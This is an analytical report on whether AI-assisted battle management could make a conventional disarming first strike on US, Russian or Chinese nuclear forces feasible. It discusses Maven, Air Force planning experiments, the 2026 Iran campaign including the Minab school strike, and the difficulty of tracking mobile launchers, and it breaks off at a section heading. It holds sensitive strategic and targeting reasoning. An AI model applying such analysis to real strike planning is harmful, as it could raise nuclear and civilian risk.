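# AI-driven battle management and the splendid first strike: nuclear stability between the United States, Russia and China

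## What a splendid first strike is and what it would have to destroy

A splendid first strike is an attack that destroys so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the enemy cannot meaningfully retaliate. No state has tried one against a nuclear-armed rival. The United States, Russia and China each try to deter attack by threatening to retaliate, and a rival capable of a splendid first strike would have little to fear from that threat. A rival whose leaders wrongly believed they could carry one out might be just as dangerous.

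During the Cold War, strategists mostly assumed that a splendid first strike would require a great many nuclear weapons. The present debate concerns a conventional version, in which non-nuclear missiles, bombs and drones destroy most of the enemy's nuclear force and missile defences stop what is left. This version relies on AI-enabled battle management, software that helps to combine sensor data, choose targets, assign weapons to them and check the results across a whole force. Although the weapons are new, most of the concepts date from about 1960.

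### The phrase and the argument behind it

Writers on strategy usually credit the phrase "splendid first strike" to Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND, a California research corporation that advised the US Air Force. RAND's analysts were using it as a working term by the end of the 1960s. *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* describes six cases of a RAND war game in which both sides make decisions about research, procurement, deployment and strike planning over ten years. American objectives ranged from a force that could only retaliate to the most ambitious, a "splendid" first-strike capability. Budgets ranged from well below actual spending at the time to about three times that level.

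A government might want to be able to launch a first strike that prevents retaliation because this would make its nuclear threats on behalf of allies believable. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from using strategic threats to deter other very provocative acts, such as an invasion of an ally. A government that threatens nuclear war over an ally's invasion has to be willing to fire first, and its willingness depends on how much damage it expects in return.

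Albert Wohlstetter, also at RAND, looked at the same problem from the defender's side. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he argued that deterrence is not automatic. It depends on the forces that would still work after an enemy attack, so people who saw the arms race as a matter of matching the other side's striking forces had misunderstood it.

A splendid first strike is often confused with two lesser kinds of attack. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons. A limited strike might destroy five of them as a warning or a bargaining move, leaving 95. A damage-limitation strike might destroy 80 to reduce the harm that retaliation could do, but the remaining 20 could still kill millions of people. A splendid first strike has to reduce the number of weapons that reach the attacker in retaliation to nearly zero. Even if the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, and each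 attempt were independent of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37 per cent.

There is no agreed threshold for "meaningful" retaliation. One leader might regard the loss of a single city as unthinkable, while another, convinced that war was coming anyway, might accept losing several. The second leader might therefore consider a strike splendid when the first would consider the same result a catastrophe. Some of the disagreement about whether a splendid first strike is possible is really about this threshold.

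### Counterforce, second strikes and stability

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and the system that commands them, as opposed to its cities. Whether a missile is a counterforce weapon therefore depends on its target. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary under President Kennedy, inherited a war plan that called for firing the nuclear arsenal all at once if the Soviet Union attacked. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, he regarded this as "spasm war" and in 1961 adopted a doctrine named "Counterforce/No Cities". He still disliked the word "counterforce" and eventually banned it in the Pentagon.

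Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The standard example is a missile submarine, a nuclear-powered boat armed with nuclear ballistic missiles. An American one carries about 90 warheads on average, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so a single boat at sea during the attack could carry out the retaliation on its own.

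Crisis stability, one of the two parts of strategic stability, exists when no side gains by striking first. If two states each keep all their nuclear bombers on one unprotected airfield, whichever attacks first disarms the other, so in a crisis each has a reason to strike early even if neither wants a war. If they keep their weapons on hidden submarines instead, that reason disappears. Analysts worried early on about war starting in a crisis, but they studied it less than they might have. Kahn (1963), in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, reported more or less formal polls of US analysts on how a nuclear war was most likely to begin. The analysts ranked an inadvertent war in a very tense crisis first, then a calculated Soviet strike in such a crisis, then a calculated American one. Yet Kahn estimated that about 90 per cent of professional attention in the 1950s had gone to a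 calculated Soviet attack in normal times, which ranked fifth.

Arms-race stability exists when no side gains by building more. It fails if, for example, one state deploys interceptors able to stop 50 warheads and its rival responds by adding 100, so that both have spent money without becoming safer. In a dissertation on nuclear rivals, Milne (2017) describes the underlying choice as whether to accept lasting mutual vulnerability and keep only a secure second strike, or to look for a way out. Kahn observed that fear of such a race can distort technical advice, and wrote that some experts argued missile defence would not work when their real concern was "excessive feasibility". Feasibility estimates in the present debate deserve the same caution, since an author may have reasons to make a strike look harder or easier than it is.

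Not everyone accepted that counterforce undermines stability. Builder (1978), in *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*, argued that the United States should openly seek such forces as a credible way to strike first, and that they would deter conflict more than invite it. He reasoned that, because of imbalances in vital interests and conventional forces, Washington needed the option of using nuclear weapons first more than Moscow did. That premise has since reversed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, see Russia's nuclear modernisation as partly an attempt to compensate for its inferior conventional forces. If Builder's argument holds today, it applies better to Russia than to the United States.

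### Three ways to stop retaliation

An attacker can destroy the enemy's weapons before launch, cut the command links so that surviving crews never receive a valid order to fire, or intercept the missiles that are launched.

Russia's leaders evidently take all three seriously. Ukraine has already shown them that conventional weapons can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft. Satellite images confirmed that its drones destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers at two air bases on 1 June 2025. Russia also keeps three Sirena-M missiles that carry no warhead, which Kristensen's team believes would transmit launch codes if other command links failed. Russia's leaders have long regarded American missile defence as a real future risk to their ability to retaliate.

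The methods reinforce one another. Suppose an attacker's opening strike destroys 180 of a defender's 200 warheads. Broken communications keep the launch order from the crews responsible for 5 of the remaining 20. Interceptors then stop 10 of the 15 that are launched, and 5 land. The same interceptors would have made almost no difference against the original 200, which is why a modest missile defence can alarm a state that also fears a disarming strike. But the attacker would have to achieve all these results on the same day, against an enemy trying to prevent them, and five warheads on large cities would still be among the worst disasters in history.

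In the conventional version, the attacker does all this without using a nuclear weapon first. Conventional explosives produce no fallout, although a hit on a stored warhead could scatter plutonium nearby. Both facts may lower the political barrier, because a president who would never order several hundred nuclear explosions might at least consider a plan that involved none.

For the country under attack, the barrier to nuclear use may be no higher than before. Under Russia's 2024 deterrence policy, nuclear use could follow reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles at Russian territory, a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones that cross the Russian border, or an attack on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. None of these conditions requires the attacking weapons to be nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues caution that outsiders don't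 know whether the Russian military has changed its plans to match. Still, an attacker who counted on Russia treating a conventional strike as purely conventional would be ignoring Russia's published policy.

### The three arsenals in 2026

The totals below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. For Russia and China, the figures for silos and mobile launchers are sums of the missile types in two tables of the same researchers' estimates in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one of Russian forces (2026) and one of Chinese forces in a later issue. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a missile and survives by moving and hiding. The table below counts only launchers for intercontinental missiles.

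| | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Silos | Mobile launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 | 0 | 14 | 65 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 126 | 198 | 13 | 60 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 343 | 132 | 6 | 20 |

"Deployed" here means on a missile or at a base with operational forces, and the remaining warheads are in storage. All the numbers are estimates, and some are less certain than they look. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Current status* (2026), a separate count, also lists 198 Russian mobile launchers but only 112 missiles in silos. It omits the 40 old SS-18 heavy missiles in the Bulletin's table and lists more missiles of the newer types.

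The American force is hardest to destroy at sea. Two of the 14 submarines are usually in long-term maintenance with no assigned missiles, and one or two others may be in port for shorter work. The submarines carry about 970 warheads in total, more than half of all deployed US warheads. An attacker could in principle target all 400 silos, which are in known locations and hold one warhead each, but would still face the submarines.

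Russia's submarines on patrol and its mobile launchers outside their garrisons are hard to find. The submarines carry about 704 deployed warheads. The mobile missiles can carry up to 558, so an attacker that found every submarine would still have to find mobile launchers carrying several hundred warheads. The bombers are the most vulnerable part of the force, as the Ukrainian drones showed, followed by the silos, which cannot move. Russia also keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes, so even those an attacker can locate may be launched before the attack arrives.

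China's mobile intercontinental missiles are probably the hardest part of its arsenal to destroy. Their 132 launch vehicles have room for about 188 warheads. China's six submarines carry 72 missiles with one warhead each, so the loss of one submarine would eliminate a sixth of its sea-based force. China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of 4,000 kilometres that can reach American bases in the western Pacific but not the American mainland. The Bulletin assumes in its table that roughly a third of these launchers have a nuclear mission. An attacker would have trouble telling them from the rest.

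Of China's 343 silos, 320 are for a new missile, the DF-31B, and China seems to have made only about half the warheads it will eventually assign to them. The US Department of Defense judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. An attacker who could not tell full silos from empty ones would have to aim weapons at all 320.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think that China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers in normal times. A surprise attack in peacetime might therefore catch the launchers without their warheads, and the storage sites would become the most valuable targets in the country. The same attack would be much harder after some weeks of crisis, once China had fitted the warheads and dispersed its mobile launchers.

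### Why the question came back

For decades a conventional splendid first strike was hardly worth discussing, because a conventional warhead has to land far closer to a hardened target than a nuclear one does, and the attacker has to know where the target is. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, written at about the time of Kahn's early work, called for a bolder effort, with far more reconnaissance, to learn the number and location of enemy forces before a war. The intelligence gap it described lasted a long time, especially for submarines and mobile missiles.

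Conventional missiles have become more accurate, and Dan Plesch and Manuel Galileo argue that they now threaten Russian and Chinese nuclear forces. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no cap on deployed strategic warheads for the first time since 1972. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) had warned of this. Outsiders had lost their official count of Russian forces well before the treaty expired. Kristensen and colleagues note that Moscow has provided no treaty data since September 2022, and it suspended its participation in 2023.

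Sensors have multiplied too, especially satellites, and they now produce more images and signals than human analysts can look through before a mobile launcher drives away. The proposed role for AI is to search this data faster. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI inside nuclear command systems still does mainly supporting work, such as predictive maintenance and training simulation. The claims about a disarming strike are instead based on AI's use in conventional forces, where software sorts the sensor data and helps commanders match weapons to targets.

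## How AI battle management turns sensor data into assigned targets

A kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to confirming its destruction. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *What is the kill chain*, divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An attacker has to get every step right for every target, so small failure rates compound. If destroying one launcher takes seven independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, the attacker will destroy it only about 70 per cent of the time. To reach 99 per cent, each step would have to succeed about 99.86 per cent of the time.

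AI has clearly made several of these steps faster, but the evidence that it has made them more reliable is much weaker. A splendid first strike needs both speed and reliability.

### From sensor to strike

Satellites, drones, radars and radio receivers collect the data. Commanders and analysts set most of the priorities for collection, and software can suggest where to look next. If no sensor covers a valley while a launcher is there, later analysis of the data won't find the launcher.

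Detection used to be the bottleneck, because the US military recorded far more than anyone could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images. Computer-vision software, which learns to recognise objects in pictures, now searches the images first. In the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, the software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and a person checks the label.

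The software can miss real targets and flag things that aren't targets. Suppose it examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets. It finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. The analysts then receive 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. They have 1,094 vehicles to check instead of 100,000, but more than nine in ten alerts are false, and the software has missed five targets.

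The next job is to fuse separate reports into one track, a running estimate of where a single object is and what it is. A radar return at noon, a radio signal at 12:05 and a photograph at 12:20 might come from one vehicle or from three. Software compares times, positions and speeds much faster than people can, and analysts settle the doubtful cases. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, has said that his analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together. If the software counts one launcher twice, the attacker wastes a weapon. Merging two launchers into one track is worse in a disarming strike, because the attacker destroys one and believes that none is left.

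Detecting a vehicle doesn't establish whose it is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 night raid by US special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State leader, in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. People still have to judge whose vehicle it is, using whatever intelligence they have, and they have more such judgements to make when software finds more objects.

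A planner then has to choose a weapon for each target. Maven includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft or missiles, which the planner can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. The ranking depends on accurate and complete data, and the database may lack facts the planner knows, such as that a bridge makes one route impossible or that another unit needs the same aircraft in an hour.

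In American practice, a person approves the strike. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction can become unclear when there are many decisions to make. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleep would have about 86 seconds for each. Staffs divide the work and prepare many targets beforehand, but a rushed reviewer may accept the AI's recommendations without checking them, a tendency known as automation bias.

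Once a weapon has been launched, faster planning no longer helps. A cruise missile travelling at 900 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, and in that time a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away. Some weapons can receive the target's new position in flight, if the sensors are still tracking the target and the radio link works.

The last step is damage assessment, in which software can compare images from before and after the strike, and analysts judge whether the target is out of action. A burnt decoy can look much like a burnt launcher. If the analysts judge wrongly, they either leave a surviving target without a second attack or waste another weapon on one already destroyed.

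Errors also carry over from one step to the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Democracy Now! in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries chain together several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws, which feed into one another. If the system misidentifies a target, the weapon can be well chosen, promptly approved and accurately delivered, and still hit the wrong thing.

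### The weapon-target assignment problem

With several weapons and several targets, choosing the best weapon for each target separately can waste weapons. Planners need the best plan for the whole set, and they can write the task as a problem in mathematics:

minimise Σ_i V_i × Π_j (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

V_i is the value of target i to the attacker, and the kill probability p_ij is the chance that weapon j destroys target i. The planner sets x_ij to 1 if weapon j goes to target i and to 0 otherwise, and can use each weapon only once. Multiplying the factors (1 − p_ij) for all the weapons sent at a target gives the chance that the target survives. Multiplying that chance by V_i and adding up the results for all targets gives the value that the attacker should expect to remain after the strike.

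Suppose an attacker has three weapons, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying whatever it attacks, and two targets, A worth 10 and B worth 4.

| Weapons on A | Weapons on B | Value left at A | Value left at B | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 4.00 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.36 | 3.36 |

The best split is two weapons on A and one on B, because a third weapon on A would remove only another 0.63 of expected value, while the first on B removes 2.8.

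In a splendid first strike, though, an attacker who fears any retaliation at all cares more about the chance of destroying both targets than about minimising the average value left. Even under the 2–1 split, that chance is only about 64 per cent.

When all the weapons are alike, a planner can find the best plan by assigning each weapon in turn to the target where it removes the most expected value. This shortcut can fail badly when the weapons differ. Suppose two targets, A and B, are worth 10 points each. The first weapon has a 0.9 chance of destroying A and a 0.8 chance of destroying B, while the second has a 0.8 chance against A and only 0.1 against B. The shortcut sends the first weapon to A. The second can then remove at most 1 more point, so an expected 10 of the 20 points remain. Sending the first weapon to B and the second to A leaves only 4.

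Checking every possible plan soon becomes impossible. Ten different weapons and ten targets allow ten billion plans if every weapon is assigned a target. A hundred of each allow 10^200, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists class the general problem as NP-hard, which means that nobody has a method that solves every large case exactly in a practical amount of time. Planners can often get close to the best answer with approximate methods, so the difficulty of the computation alone would not stop an attacker. Real plans add further constraints, such as aircraft that share tankers or strikes that must land in the same minute. Missile defence involves the same problem, with interceptors as the weapons and incoming warheads as the targets. Software for Golden Dome, the planned American shield, would have to solve it within minutes.

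An attacker does better by checking the results of the first shots before assigning the rest. In the three-weapon example, if the attacker fires one weapon at each target, sees exactly what happened, and sends the third to A if A survived or to B if only B did, the expected value of the surviving targets falls from 2.10 to about 1.51. Fast software makes such re-planning practical for hundreds of targets at once. But checking takes time, and in a disarming strike the enemy can use that time to launch its surviving nuclear missiles. The attacker therefore has to choose between firing everything at once, which wastes weapons, and pausing to check, which risks retaliation.

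Wrong inputs weaken a strike more than a slightly imperfect plan does. The formula multiplies the survival chances as if each weapon's failure were independent of the others. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that A has moved without the attacker knowing. If it has, every weapon aimed at the old position misses. Under the 2–1 split, the expected value left is then 6.65, more than three times the figure calculated for the plan. Even a hundred weapons aimed at that position would leave, on average, half of A's value. Better assignment software can't fix this, because the error is in the sensor data.

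### Maven and the American command systems

The Maven Smart System is the closest thing the United States has to battle-management software for a whole force. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Users can select a target, compare the available weapons, order a strike and watch the result in one program. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

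The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the comparison is fair, the number of analysts may no longer limit how many targets a headquarters can process. But an exercise is easier than a war, and the result concerns how much work a small staff can do rather than how often it is right.

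Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also let analysts question the data in ordinary English, and help them develop possible courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson, for a book on Maven, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS, which draws on the book, does not explain how either figure was measured.

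Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model until 2026. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, which the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which carry secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that some of the companies were still finalising details, and the announcements gave no date for the models to go live.

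Maven still switched models quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that it had made the switch "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He reported that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. He gave no error rates for any of the models. A new model can make different mistakes from the old one, and analysts have to learn to spot them.

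A memo of 9 March 2026 from Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which makes it a permanent part of the US military with its own line in the defence budget. According to Bloomberg (2026), the memo said this would allow rigorous testing and create clear accountability. Palantir's contract had already grown from $480 million in 2024 to a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion a year later, and in October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The promised accountability is harder to see from outside, because after the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, its spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

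A strike on a nuclear arsenal would need one plan for bombers, ships, submarines, ground-based missiles and satellites, which belong to different services. The Pentagon calls the ability to connect them Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. It is a concept that covers many programmes, including the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system. CSIS also cites an April 2025 report by a congressional watchdog, which found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals and tracked progress towards them. The services were duplicating each other's work, and restrictive data rules were hindering the effort.

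People disagree about how much authority the software should have. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop (*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026) that sharing a picture of the battlefield and commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things". The official thought commanders might begin targeting directly from Maven once it became a program of record, instead of passing its suggestions to people for review. That would save time, and minutes could decide the outcome of a disarming strike, but it would also remove the step at which someone might notice a mistake.

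### Chinese and Russian systems

China has announced less, and most of what outsiders know comes from technical journals, trade reports and foreign research. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) describes a joint command centre in Beijing with subordinate command posts that may be underground, on the road or in the air. China seems to be building a layered network of sensors that includes long-range radars, early-warning satellites and radars for low-flying cruise missiles. Joint command posts in each military region would analyse and distribute the data. Saalman infers that AI would help China's missile force sift this data and pass on warnings quickly, but no measured performance supports this inference.

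Saalman also finds reports of AI that supports decision-making and situational awareness in Chinese radars, early-warning aircraft and bombers. Such AI would be at least as useful for defence as for attack. A country that detects incoming missiles sooner can disperse its launchers sooner, so American planners can't assume that AI will speed up only their own side.

Russia's systems are even harder to assess. Russia opened a National Defence Management Centre in Moscow in 2014 to bring together reports from across its armed forces, and its troops use a portable kit called Strelets to send target coordinates to aircraft and artillery. Both predate the current wave of AI, and neither is evidence that Russia has an equivalent of Maven.

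### What the Air Force measured

The best public measurements come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second, in the summer of 2025, tested weapon assignment. Six companies and one military team watched battle-management crews work without help, then built tools to recommend a weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

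Their accuracy was about the same as that of the human crews. For one algorithm, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force calculated that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. This is encouraging for developers who had only two weeks, but somebody or something would still have to weed out the invalid solutions. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and if 70 per cent were valid, 90 of those 300 would have to be rejected.

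American, Canadian and British personnel took part in the third experiment, in September 2025, which moved on to whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance to support it. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the Air Force's finding that the software needed less than a minute for a plan, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human ones. Henley gives no scores for the other tools. One American participant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point.

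The 49-percentage-point gap probably exaggerates the software's advantage. John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). They gave participants about 20 pages of new material, unclassified stand-ins for real weapons data, and an hour under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet so its software could read them. The simulation could not fully model weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves.

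None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that forces can carry out. Still, the speed advantage is large enough to matter despite most of these caveats. Even if experienced planners on familiar equipment needed only five minutes, software that took one would let a commander re-plan five times as often. The experiments are much weaker evidence that software would make fewer errors in a real attack, where the enemy would be jamming sensors and setting out decoys.

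### The war against Iran

The United States began a large air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said that the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to CSIS, the military struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed.

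The pace then slowed. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, and the CENTCOM fact sheet of 6 April gives more than 13,000 in all. That is roughly 420 a day for the rest of the first 13 days and 280 a day over the next 25. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, and the later decline suggests that something other than software limited the pace, perhaps a shortage of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* reports that the war depleted the US Navy's stock of Tomahawk cruise missiles. Finding targets faster also uses up weapons faster, and an attack on Russia or China would need far more weapons on the first day.

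The most relevant figure for re-planning is the number of dynamic targets, which US forces attacked in real time. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted 4,000 among the 13,000 targets, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is about 105 a day for 38 days, so forces using AI support can evidently sustain a high rate of unplanned strikes. The count doesn't cover dynamic targets that escaped, or how long each attack took from detection to impact.

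On the first day of the campaign, a well-documented targeting error led to a strike on a primary school in the city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 165 to more than 170, and most of the dead were students. A preliminary US inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target because it had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, satellite images showed that a fence had separated the building from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reports that the coordinates came from the old record.

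Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said people were at fault. Later reporting partly supports them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency". It matters little for judging a disarming strike whether the software or its users caused the error, because an attacker would depend on both, under far greater time pressure. The record that led to the wrong building in Minab was ten years old, but a mobile launcher's recorded location could be just as wrong after an hour.

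Nobody has shown that AI made American targeting more accurate overall. Shabibi's investigation of Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's software in December 2017, found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. It reports that harm rose afterwards, but the number of strikes that used the software remains classified, so the rise can't confidently be attributed to Maven.

The Iran campaign shows that a modern military with AI support can process and strike thousands of targets, and keep doing so for weeks. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could miss targets and try again the next day without risking nuclear retaliation. Caine said that 38 days of attacks destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defences. That was enough to let American aircraft operate, but if an attacker destroyed the same share of Russia's deployed warheads, about 360 would be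 left. The war's closest parallel to a disarming strike was the hunt for Iran's mobile missile launchers, and any launcher that escaped could fire only conventional missiles.

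## Finding and following mobile missile launchers

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, tell it apart from other vehicles, and hit it before it drives away. Better satellites and software help most with the first two steps. Hitting the launcher depends on how far it can travel before the weapon lands.

### How far a launcher can get

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher and the attacker then loses sight of it for 30 minutes. At 40 kilometres an hour the launcher can travel 20 kilometres, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If it has to stay on a single road, it is somewhere on a 40-kilometre stretch. After an hour the circle quadruples to about 5,000 square kilometres, but the stretch of road only doubles to 80 kilometres. A launcher is therefore much harder to follow in a dense road network, or where it can leave the road.

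An attacker with nuclear weapons could try to destroy everything in the area. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could use several roads or drive off them. Destroying Russia's 198 mobile intercontinental launchers at ten warheads each would take 1,980 warheads, more than the United States has deployed.

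Such a barrage would be expensive with conventional weapons even if the launcher stayed on the road. If each warhead destroyed any launcher within 50 metres, covering the 40 kilometres of road would take about 400 warheads. Covering the 1,260 square kilometres it could reach off the road would take at least 160,000, which is impractical. A conventional attacker therefore needs to know where the launcher is almost until the moment of impact.

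Long flight times make it difficult to hit a launcher before it moves. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes, and cruise missiles from aircraft or submarines would take hours to reach strategic targets deep inside Russia or China. Updating the target's location in flight would help, but Fetter and Sankaran note that the United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Conventional weapons that accept updates run the same risk. A drone already overhead can strike within minutes, if it survives the enemy's air defences until a launcher appears.

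### What the sensors can see

Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours. Launchers can also move between satellite passes. The company Planet's 21 high-resolution satellites passed over a given place six times a day on average, and it planned to raise this to as many as 30 times. Even 30 evenly spaced passes would be 48 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher to drive 32 kilometres.

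Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its path into a detailed image of the ground. It can also penetrate some covers that block a camera's view. In 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020), analysts used a commercial radar image to find a North Korean submarine and a test barge under a dockside awning.

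A second kind of radar, called ground moving target indication, detects vehicles because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the returning radar pulses. One Canadian satellite has detected cars travelling as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. A parked launcher produces no such change, so a crew can avoid detection by this radar by stopping. The attacker then has to find the launcher again with an imaging radar, which may be pointed somewhere else.

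Watching a whole country in this way takes many satellites. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, whose most capable option, with 21 large radar satellites, would have cost $66–95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at a resolution of one metre 20 to 40 per cent of the time. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched for fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Raising the imaging figure to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. Congress had already cancelled an early programme of this kind over its cost.

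Individual radar satellites have since become much cheaper, but watching a large area still costs perhaps half as much as before, or about the same, leaving inflation aside. ICEYE, a Finnish company, builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each scans only about a hundredth of the area that one of the Budget Office's satellites would have covered, so matching one of those would take around 100 small satellites, at $500 million to $1 billion. Using many small satellites also shortens the gaps between passes, and launch costs have fallen from about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

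Aircraft and drones can get closer than satellites and stay over one area for hours, but they can't fly over Russia or China in peacetime, and in a war they would have to get past strong air defences. Satellites and aircraft can also locate a radio transmitter by comparing readings of its signal from several positions, but only when the launcher's crew, or someone travelling with them, transmits.

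### Recognising a launcher among trucks

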